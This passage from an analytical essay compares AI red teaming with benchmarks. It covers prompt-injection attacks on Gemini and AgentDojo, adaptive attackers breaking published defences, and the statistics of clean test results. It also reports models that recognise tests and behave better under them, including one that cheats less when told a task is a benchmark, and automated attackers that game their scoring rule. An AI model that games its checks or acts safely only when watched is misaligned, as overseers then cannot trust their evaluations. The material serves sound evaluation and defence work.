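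Testing against a specification resembles ordinary QA and could miss unknown harms. If the specification doesn't cover missing bank warnings, a team that looked only for breaches would ignore them. Wang and colleagues avoid this by also asking red teams to look for harms beyond the specification, including threats that emerged after it was written.

Similarly, after a red-team campaign, OpenAI staff decide whether each worrying example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. This suggests a more reliable way to distinguish open-ended red teaming from benchmarking than whether the test covers a model or a system. Benchmark writers must define failure before they can score anything, whereas a red team can report a strange output and let others decide afterwards whether it is a failure.

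Product specifications also have a disadvantage, because a developer with lax rules can easily meet them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that researchers should hold all developers to a common standard of harm, but doubt that people will agree on one. Even an imperfect common standard is useful to anyone choosing between products.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, call red teaming and benchmarking complementary. They grant that benchmarks make it easy to compare many models on the same data, while red teaming takes much more human effort. Naphade and colleagues, for instance, put 2,680 prompts to each of 14 models and had another model score the answers. Excluding two models whose providers blocked every prompt, the scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means a model refused everything. Fourteen red teams would have taken far longer and could not have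 produced such a ranking, because they would have followed different leads. But if one of them had found a new failure, it would take little effort to add it to the shared prompts and check the other 13 models for it.

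## Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

The second argument for separating red teaming from benchmarks is that red teamers can choose each input after seeing the system's last response, while benchmark writers choose all their inputs before seeing the system. A benchmark therefore measures how often a system fails on a fixed set of inputs, whereas a red team tries to find out whether a determined attacker can make it fail.

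### Average failure and worst failure

Both quantities have exact definitions. Let D be a distribution of inputs, for example the mix of hostile emails that a benchmark's writers consider typical. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on input x, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average failure rate is

A = E[J(x)], with x drawn at random from D.

E is the expected value, so A is the chance that the system fails on one random input. A benchmark estimates A by dividing the number of failures by the number of items.

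The worst failure depends on an opponent with a limited budget. Suppose the opponent can make B attempts and follows a strategy s, a rule for picking each input in the light of all the earlier responses. Then

W(B) = the maximum, over all strategies s, of Pr[at least one of the B attempts fails the system].

W(B) is the chance that the best possible attacker succeeds at least once within the budget. The budget could also be a sum of money or an amount of computing time. The threat model determines which strategies to consider.

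A and W(B) can differ greatly. Suppose a hostile email has three features, each feature comes in ten versions, and the assistant obeys only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If D makes all combinations equally likely, A is 0.1 per cent, and a benchmark of 300 emails drawn from D will record no failures about three times in four. Suppose also that the summary changes slightly whenever the scammer gets one more feature right. The scammer can vary the first feature until the summary changes, keep that version, and then do the same with the second and third. This takes at most 30 emails, so the attack is certain to succeed within that number and W(30) = 1.

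The scammer's advantage comes from reading the replies. Somebody who had to write 30 different emails in advance would have only a 3 per cent chance of including the right one. A benchmark enlarged to 100,000 emails would almost certainly include the dangerous combination, but the failure rate would still be about 0.1 per cent, which looks negligible. Real emails also differ in far more than three ways, so nobody can list all the combinations.

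Many experiments measure a mixture of the two quantities. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google tests its Gemini models. Their attacker has to write one message, x, without knowing u, which covers the user's request and the private data the assistant holds. The attacker therefore looks for the x that maximises E[J(x, u)], which is a worst case over messages and an average over users. If one message works on half of all users and a different message works on the other half, the measured rate is 50 per cent, although an attacker who could tailor the message to each user would always succeed.

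Shi and colleagues use a battery to illustrate the difference between safety and security. Safety concerns how often the battery fails in normal use, while security concerns how easily an adversary can remotely make it fail. A benchmark of fixed jailbreaks investigates a security problem with a method suited to safety problems.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had already met this problem in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, often too little for people to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. From about 2014, researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers kept breaking them.

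Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Attackers usually find pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel an image by following the gradient, which shows how each small change affects the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences hid or scrambled the gradient, sometimes by accident, so standard attacks failed even though such pixel changes still existed. Using attacks that worked around this, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The accuracy of four of the defended classifiers fell to zero on attacked images.

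One of the two remaining defences trained the classifier on new attacks that its developers kept finding throughout training. It kept 47 per cent accuracy under the adaptive attacks, which did not contradict the developers' claims. So a defence can survive an adaptive attack, but showing this is much harder than showing a break, because the defender has to rule out every method of attack and not just find one that works.

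Almost no papers on such defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen of the recent defences they selected. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. An attack is adaptive only to a particular defence, so reusing it unchanged in the next paper can turn it into a fixed test.

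### Retesting defences for language models

Language models now have many defences, such as filters that look for planted instructions, warnings to the model, and special training. In Google's experiments, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker some of the user's private data, such as a passport number. All the data and conversations were synthetic. Three automated attackers wrote, tested and revised the planted text. Shi and colleagues then tested the most successful text on conversations the attackers hadn't seen.

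They tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, first with text that attackers had developed against the undefended model, then with attackers that could adapt to each defence. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the reused text in 16 of the 24 pairings of attacker and defence. One attacker's success rate rose from 18 to 82 per cent when it could adapt to a defence that marks outside text and tells the model not to trust it.

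In the other eight pairings, the attackers did worse when they adapted. Against a defence that used a second model to check the response against the outside text, the same attacker's success rate fell from 68 to 5 per cent after it adapted. Shi and colleagues suspect that defences of this sort give the attacker unhelpful feedback, much as some image defences scrambled the gradient. But a real opponent could still use the text from before the adaptation, so the worst case against that defence is at least 68 per cent. An adaptive test can only put a lower limit on W(B), because a better attacker may exist. Two of the eight defences held every attacker, adaptive or not, to 11 per cent or less.

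Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had succeeded. The success rate on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92 per cent for that model to 18 per cent for Gemini 2.5. But when the attackers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the strongest attacker succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in the calendar scenario and 53.6 per cent in the email scenario. The older prompts covered a wider mix of tools and data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 18 per cent. Even so, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only the old prompts. The training did help, since the same attacker had succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time in both scenarios against Gemini 2.0. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions cut the success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2 per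 cent.

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a broader retest, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of them. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work, including automated search, attacker models that learn from their successes, and human red teamers.

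Nasr and colleagues' most detailed figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools to carry out tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. On 80 test cases, they compared AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed template, with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per case. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for two of the four models they tested.

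| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
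| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON (runs the model a second time as a check) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest evidence for the argument. The template never worked on this model, even with no defence, so the fixed test gave all eight set-ups the same perfect score. The search succeeded in between 47 and 81 per cent of cases. (The 81 per cent doesn't show that the Protect AI filter made matters worse, because the researchers left out some tasks when they tested it.)

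The figures show a smaller gap than the paper's headline, which contrasts near-zero rates with rates above 90 per cent. Many of the near-zero rates come from the defences' original papers. In the retest on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed template still worked 15 to 28 per cent of the time against five of the seven defences. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded less than 90 per cent of the time against every defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would change that, but they didn't test it. They also left out defences that make the assistant fix its plan before it reads any outside material, because the attack could hardly ever succeed against those.

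More than 500 people took part in the human part of the study, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The competitors and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The humans had an advantage in this comparison because many people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

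The competition also gives a real example of the gap between A and W(B). Competitors broke every challenge in the study, including GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting with MELON as its defence, where only 1.1 per cent of submissions succeeded. Anyone who sampled a few of those submissions would have thought the defence nearly perfect.

### When developers tune to the benchmark

A public benchmark gradually becomes less useful as developers train on its items or adjust their defences until the score improves. Developers may do this in good faith, because published attacks are the obvious material for teaching a model what to resist. But a model or filter can learn to recognise the wording of those attacks without getting better at resisting new ones. Training then lowers A for the benchmark's own inputs but may leave W(B) almost unchanged.

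Gemini's fall from 92 to 18 per cent on old attacks is partly an example of this. Another is Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported a 2 per cent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attack, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent with their search. Whole families of attack can also become less effective. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested jailbreaks that ask the model to play a fixed character and found that they did worse than the baseline on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's explanation is that developers have probably trained newer models against these characters. A benchmark made up of such jailbreaks would now give excellent scores to models that might still be vulnerable to other attacks.

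In most of machine learning, a system that fits its examples too closely still does fairly well on similar cases. Nasr and colleagues point out that this isn't enough for a defence, because attackers have an incentive to look for dissimilar cases. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

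Tuning to known attacks still has some value because many scammers copy published attacks and give up when those fail. A fixed benchmark measures protection against them reasonably well. Keeping the test items secret would stop developers from training on them and make the score more trustworthy. But every defence would still face the same items, so the score would remain an average over a fixed collection.

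### Standardising the attacker

The argument has a weakness, however, because a benchmark can keep the attacker's procedure fixed instead of the attacker's inputs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a benchmark on top of AgentDojo and a related set of tasks. In each of six rounds per target, a language model reviews the results of earlier attacks, proposes explanations for them, and writes a new attack. Its only feedback is how often each attack succeeded, which a real attacker could also observe, and it isn't told which defence the target uses.

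Ma and colleagues used it on ten defences and five main models. On GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but let through 28 per cent of the adaptive ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6 per cent of the fixed attacks and 33.4 per cent of the adaptive ones. Some defences that restrict what the assistant can do, instead of trying to recognise hostile text, held up much better. One of them, CaMeL, was the most effective overall, although it prevented the assistant from completing many ordinary tasks.

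AutoDojo is a benchmark in most respects, since it has a fixed budget and a fixed scoring rule and anyone can run it, but its inputs change in response to the defence. A red team that only uses a prepared list of prompts doesn't adapt at all. The argument from adaptation therefore supports a firm distinction between tests with fixed inputs and tests with adaptive ones, which isn't exactly the same as the distinction between benchmarks and red teaming.

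A standard attacker can also go out of date, though probably more slowly than a standard list of attacks. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a newer defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The researchers left it out of their adaptive tests because it put so little pressure on the defence, but they stress that this applies only to that attack and model. AutoDojo's users can give it new attacks to build on, which should help it stay current. Ma and colleagues have also released a library of attacks they had already optimised, but a developer who runs only those is using a fixed test set.

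### Worst cases and ordinary risk

Another objection is that searching for the worst case exaggerates the danger to ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Similarly, Google tested the core Gemini model without the product's other safeguards, and assumed that nobody would limit or monitor the attacker's attempts. A scammer who has to send hundreds of strange emails to a monitored account might well get caught.

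The way a search is run can also inflate the measured success rate. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes an automated attacker that stopped as soon as it had ten successes, which pushes the rate up. The paper therefore uses its figures to compare defences, not to estimate how often attacks would work in practice.

A company that wants to predict next month's losses needs the average success rate of attacks, not just the knowledge that a very skilled attacker could eventually get through. If customers of the email assistant receive 1,000 hostile messages a month and 1 per cent succeed, the company should expect about ten incidents. But that rate can change overnight. Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop, and that the resulting text worked across many different conversations. If a scammer finds text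 like that and sends it to 100,000 people, the typical hostile message becomes about as effective as the worst one.

A benchmark's average can also misrepresent ordinary risk, because it depends on the mix of inputs. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside material. With GPT-4o mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43 per cent of cases when the user spelled out what to do, 64 per cent when the user left some details to a document, such as the amount of a bill, and 88 per cent when the user told the assistant to do whatever a document asked. If 80 per cent of the requests in a test set were of the first type and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the average would be about 50 per cent. If 80 per cent were of the third type instead, it would be about 81 per cent. The average is a good guide to ordinary risk only if the benchmark's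 writers know how people use the product.

For failures that involve no opponent, such as missed deadlines, the average is usually the right measure, because the company mainly needs to know how often they happen. Ordinary tests are also needed to judge defences, since an assistant that refuses to do anything is perfectly secure but useless. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its normal tasks with no defence and only 39 per cent with PIGuard. An adaptive attack alone would not have shown this drop.

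### Can machines adapt?

Automated attackers can now adapt to the defences they face. AutoDojo, for example, tailors its attacks to defences that nobody has described to it. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the particular defence is therefore no longer true if taken literally. Adaptation is no longer a clear reason to treat red teaming as human work and benchmarks as the work of machines.

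Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, who both worked on the 2020 paper, later helped create *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a direct test of how far such attacks can be automated. Language-model agents were given the paper and code for a defence of an image classifier and asked to break it. The collection had 51 defences in researchers' own, often messy, code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on each set broke 21 per cent of the real defences and 75 per cent of the exercises. By July, an ensemble of agents broke 37 per cent and 87 per cent. Claude Opus 4 was among the strongest models tested and is now several generations old, so these figures almost certainly understate what agents can do today.

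*Claudini* (2026) went further by having agents invent the attack methods. The agents, including one based on Claude Opus 4.6, could read more than 30 earlier methods, write new ones and test them repeatedly without human help. The best new methods had a 100 per cent success rate against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier automated method after tuning. The attacks only had to make the model output a single word, and they required full access to its inner workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products. The agents had developed these methods on other models, for a different task, so the result shows that they can improve general attack methods, not that they can tailor one to a particular defence. In a separate experiment, they did develop methods against a particular safety filter, and these reached a success rate of 80 per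 cent, compared with less than 50 per cent for existing methods.

The 2020 paper's conclusion has held up less well than its argument that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The newer results fit that argument. Nasr and colleagues chose different methods for different defences and wrote scoring rules to suit them. *Claudini*'s agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning earlier methods, and they did much worse when they started with only one. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least have to survive this kind of automated attack.

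Automated attackers also need supervision, because they sometimes adapt to the scoring rule instead of the defence. One attacker in the study by Nasr and colleagues earned high scores by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, so those scores didn't measure how well the defence worked. In one *Claudini* run, an agent that could find no more real improvements began searching for lucky random starting points and making its attacks longer than the permitted limit. These tricks raised its scores on the example it was practising on but didn't work on new ones.

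## What a clean result proves

A red team that breaks a system proves that the system can fail. It is harder to say what a clean result proves, whether a red team finds nothing or a model passes every test in a benchmark. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public account of how it tested that model, rightly cautions in a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A clean result still establishes something, though, and anyone can calculate roughly how much. Kaur (2026) does this for both benchmarks and red-team campaigns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, but it helps to settle whether the two produce different kinds of evidence.

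### No failures in n tries

Suppose the email assistant fails on a proportion p of hostile emails, and a tester draws each test email independently from the same mix. The assistant handles one email safely with probability 1 − p, so it handles n in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance (0.999^520) of passing every prompt in a 520-prompt test, the size of AdvBench. If the true rate is 1 in 100, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, so the same test will almost certainly expose the fault.

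A developer usually has the opposite problem of having a clean result but not knowing the true rate. The standard approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would appear only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

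If none of 520 prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174. For the 300 emails in the assistant's benchmark, it is about 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95 per cent or more of such tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this system's failure rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

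Developers could publish these bounds at no extra cost. But in Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI companies, only one result came with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

### How far a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell a company how much more confident to be after the test than before it. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses: the system either has a worrying failure rate p or an acceptable rate, which in the main examples is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For a clean sheet it is

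Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

If the ratio Λ is 1, a clean result is equally likely from the worrying system and the acceptable one, so it should not change anyone's belief. The further Λ falls below 1, the more strongly a clean result favours the acceptable system. The updated odds that the system is the worrying one are the prior odds multiplied by Λ.

With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, the worrying system would produce a clean result 59 per cent of the time and the acceptable one 77 per cent. The ratio of these chances, Λ, is 0.77, so somebody who started at even odds should lower the probability that the system is the worrying one from 50 per cent to 44. With a worrying rate of 1 in 100, the chances of a clean result are 0.5 and 7.4 per cent, Λ is 0.073, and the same person should go from 50 per cent to 7.

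By the same formula, reducing the odds to a chosen fraction τ of their earlier value takes roughly −2 ln τ / p prompts, so testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The table gives Kaur's exact figures.

| What a clean result would support | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the worrying system fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
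| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is enough for everything in the first column of the table and the top row of the second, but for nothing in the later columns. A perfect score on AdvBench is therefore good evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred prompts, but very poor evidence about those that happen once in ten thousand.

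The row a company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers it 100 times worse to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. The regulator should then allow release only if the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start out even, the company needs the bottom row. If earlier evidence has brought them down to 1 to 10, the row above is enough.

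Kaur then estimates that if a developer can afford at most 100,000 prompts, a benchmark is useless as proof of safety against failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000, because a clean result can't even halve the odds. Kaur doesn't say that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good measurements. That limit is an assumption about budgets. A developer who could run a million prompts would move the boundary to about 1 in 720,000, though writing a million independent prompts would be hard.

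A stricter judge can also help. If the email benchmark counted any trace of the planted instruction as a failure, and such traces were ten times as common as working links, the test would need only a tenth as many emails to detect a trace as to detect a working link. But the result is evidence about working links only if the two kinds of failure tend to occur in the same systems.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

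Suppose exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a failure. The worrying system is twice as likely as the acceptable one to fail on a given prompt, but the 519 successes slightly favour the acceptable one. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 0.77 = 1.54.

This is easier to compare with the clean sheet's 0.77 when both ratios are converted to bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm and ignoring the sign. One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds, and two bits multiply or divide them by four. The single failure carries 0.63 bits and the clean sheet 0.38. Kaur calculates that the two carry equal evidence at a rate of about 0.69/n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. The table adds the direction of the evidence to Kaur's figures.

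| Worrying rate | Clean sheet in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits towards safe | 2.77 bits towards safe |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits towards safe | 0.88 bits towards safe |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 bits towards safe | 0.63 bits towards unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 bits towards safe | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits towards safe | 0.996 bits towards unsafe |

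Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure above the crossing rate, and weaker evidence below it. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, the worrying system would be expected to fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure also suggests that the system is acceptable, though less strongly than a clean result does. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result stronger, only when the worrying rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

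A company testing for common failures should look at the overall results and not be alarmed by one bad answer, but when it tests for rare failures, it should take one bad answer much more seriously than many good ones.

Sometimes the company wants to know whether a system can ever do something, such as give working instructions for a weapon, rather than how often it does. For that question, a reproduced failure is close to proof. If the chance of a spurious finding is 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio is 100. A clean result is almost no evidence either way, however long the test, because a system that shows the ability very rarely would probably pass too. Kaur warns against comparing the two figures to make benchmarks look weak, since they answer different questions. Still, because a reproduced failure is such strong evidence, a red team's report of one working attack can be very useful without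 a failure rate.

### The same formula for a red team

Nothing in the calculation requires the tester to choose the inputs in advance. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n clean campaigns is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n,

which is the benchmark formula with different probabilities in it. A clean campaign is informative only if the campaign would usually break an unsafe system and seldom a safe one.

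In Kaur's example, the red team breaks an unsafe system with probability q₁ = 0.9 and a safe one with probability q₀ = 0.1. If half of 100 systems are unsafe, it would break 45 of the 50 unsafe systems and 5 of the 50 safe ones. Of the 50 systems with a clean result, 5 are unsafe, so one clean campaign reduces the chance that a system is unsafe from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

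Now suppose the red team is so aggressive, or its judge so quick to count an attack as successful, that it also breaks 85 per cent of acceptable systems. It still breaks 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, so its reported success rate against them would be the same. But among the systems it fails to break, 40 per cent are unsafe. Five clean campaigns of this sort provide only 2.92 bits, less than one campaign of the first sort. If q₀ were also 0.9, a clean result would provide no evidence either way.

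Kaur stresses that these rates are illustrations, not measurements of any real red team. The first pair is also rather generous. Suppose the acceptable system differs from the unsafe one only in that each attempt is half as likely to work. A campaign that breaks the unsafe system 90 per cent of the time would then break the acceptable one about 68 per cent of the time, rather than 10 per cent. A clean campaign would provide 1.66 bits, as much as 2,300 prompts would. That is still a lot, but a campaign can probably separate systems as sharply as in Kaur's example only if they differ in kind, for instance because only one of them can act on instructions in an email.

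This suggests that benchmarks and red teams produce the same kind of evidence about safety. The same formula applies to both, but they differ in how well a single trial distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one. A benchmark prompt usually does this poorly, so evaluators use hundreds of them, while a few good red-team campaigns are enough because each one does it well.

For common harms, the benchmark is generally stronger evidence. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, 520 clean prompts provide 3.78 bits, more than the clean campaign in Kaur's favourable example. At 1 in 20, they provide 19.5 bits, as much as six such campaigns, for far less human effort. At 1 in 10,000, they provide 0.04 bits, so a campaign is much better if an attacker can find the failure.

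For Kaur, the most important open question about these results is whether attackers can find very rare failures efficiently. It is possible in a simple case, that of the scammer who varied one feature of an email at a time. A clean run of 30 such emails would have proved that no dangerous combination existed, but only because the assistant's summaries gave the scammer clues. Without those clues, 30 clean emails would be very weak evidence of that.

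### A hundred probes are one trial

The formula is easy to misuse by choosing the wrong n. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts this as one trial. The messages aren't independent, because they share the expert's ideas, habits and blind spots. An expert who never thinks of hiding instructions in a calendar invitation will miss that route in all 100 messages. The number of messages affects q₁ rather than n, since a longer campaign is more likely to break an unsafe system.

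To get a second trial, the company has to start again with another person, or with an automated attacker given a new random starting point, and carry nothing over from the first attempt. Suppose five experts each send 100 messages and nobody succeeds. The correct n is 5, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. Treating the messages as 500 independent prompts and applying the rule of three would wrongly give a bound of 0.6 per cent. A single clean campaign gives a bound of 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

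So a clean campaign means almost nothing unless the company has separate evidence of how good the team is, and it has to get that evidence from a positive control. Biologists use the term for a sample known to contain what they are testing for. If the test misses it there, a negative result elsewhere means nothing. For a red team, the control is a system that definitely has the weakness. The email assistant's developer could retrain a copy to obey certain planted instructions and give it to the red teams without telling them. If 18 of 20 teams broke it, q₁ would be about 0.9.

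According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a clean result reflects a secure system or a weak red team.

Even if all ten teams break the control, the reasoning behind the rule of three shows only that the true success rate is probably at least 74 per cent. With q₀ at 0.1, a clean campaign would then reduce the odds by a factor of 3.5, compared with nine in Kaur's example. The control may also be easier to break than the real product, because a weakness that developers plant may be cruder than one that arises by accident.

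Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe enough. For prompt injection, a candidate might be an assistant that commits to its plan before reading any outside material. Most other harms have no obvious candidate. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit for q₀, which will understate the value of a clean result.

### Prompts that resemble each other

A benchmark's n can also overstate the number of independent tests. Benchmark writers often produce prompts by rewording a small number of templates, and a model that resists one version will tend to resist the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts made from each template and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor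 is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57 to roughly 2 per cent.

Repeated answers cause the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, an early model. Claude 2 gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than answers. For one of the four prompts, about half the answers were harmful. Based on these figures, an estimated 0.3 to 3.1 per cent of prompts can produce a harmful answer. The share of answers that were harmful can't be calculated from them, though it matters more to users because each user gets one answer.

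### Test inputs unlike real use

These calculations describe the mix of inputs in the test. They don't predict failures in real use unless real inputs resemble the test inputs, and a larger sample can't correct a mismatch. In Gaikwad's translated benchmark, for example, zero failures on 75 English requests gives an upper bound of 3.9 per cent on the English failure rate. That bound doesn't apply to speakers of Hindi or Yoruba, because the failure rate in the other five languages was more than twice as high.

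Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real people had put to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This may not be a serious fault, since most people aren't attacking anything and an attack benchmark is supposed to look unusual. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. OpenAI says developers in its own field have a related bias, because they usually design evaluations with particular failures in mind and so favour settings where those failures have already occurred.

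A red team's clean result also applies mainly to the kind of attacker it simulated. If the team played a scammer who could only send emails and found nothing, that is little evidence that the system would withstand a dishonest employee. A positive control, in which a weakness is planted to check that the team can find it, won't reveal this gap if the planted weakness can be reached only by email.

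### Models that recognise a test

The calculations also depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is becoming less safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

If an unsafe model behaves well when it detects a test, q₁ falls. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time, but the model detects half of all campaigns and behaves perfectly in those. q₁ is then 0.45. With q₀ still at 0.1, a clean result provides 0.7 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 per cent to only 38 per cent. A positive control may not reveal this, because the control model may be worse than the real one at detecting tests.

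More prompts won't solve the problem either. If the model concludes early on that it is in a test and behaves well from then on, 10,000 clean answers may all result from that one conclusion and so provide little more evidence than a single trial. This seems to have affected Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found nothing egregious, but according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), it felt it had gained little evidence because the model recognised the tests.

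In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to respond properly when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect models to look safer in tests than they are.

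Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92 per cent of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18 per cent when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection. This is plausibly because a model looking for planted instructions treats a genuine warning as one of them and ignores it. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose, although this is only a correlation.

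*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that points the other way. Models were given a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and these figures come from one task, so they may not replicate exactly. But a company that tested Fable 5.2 on an obvious benchmark like this could easily have underestimated how often it cheats.

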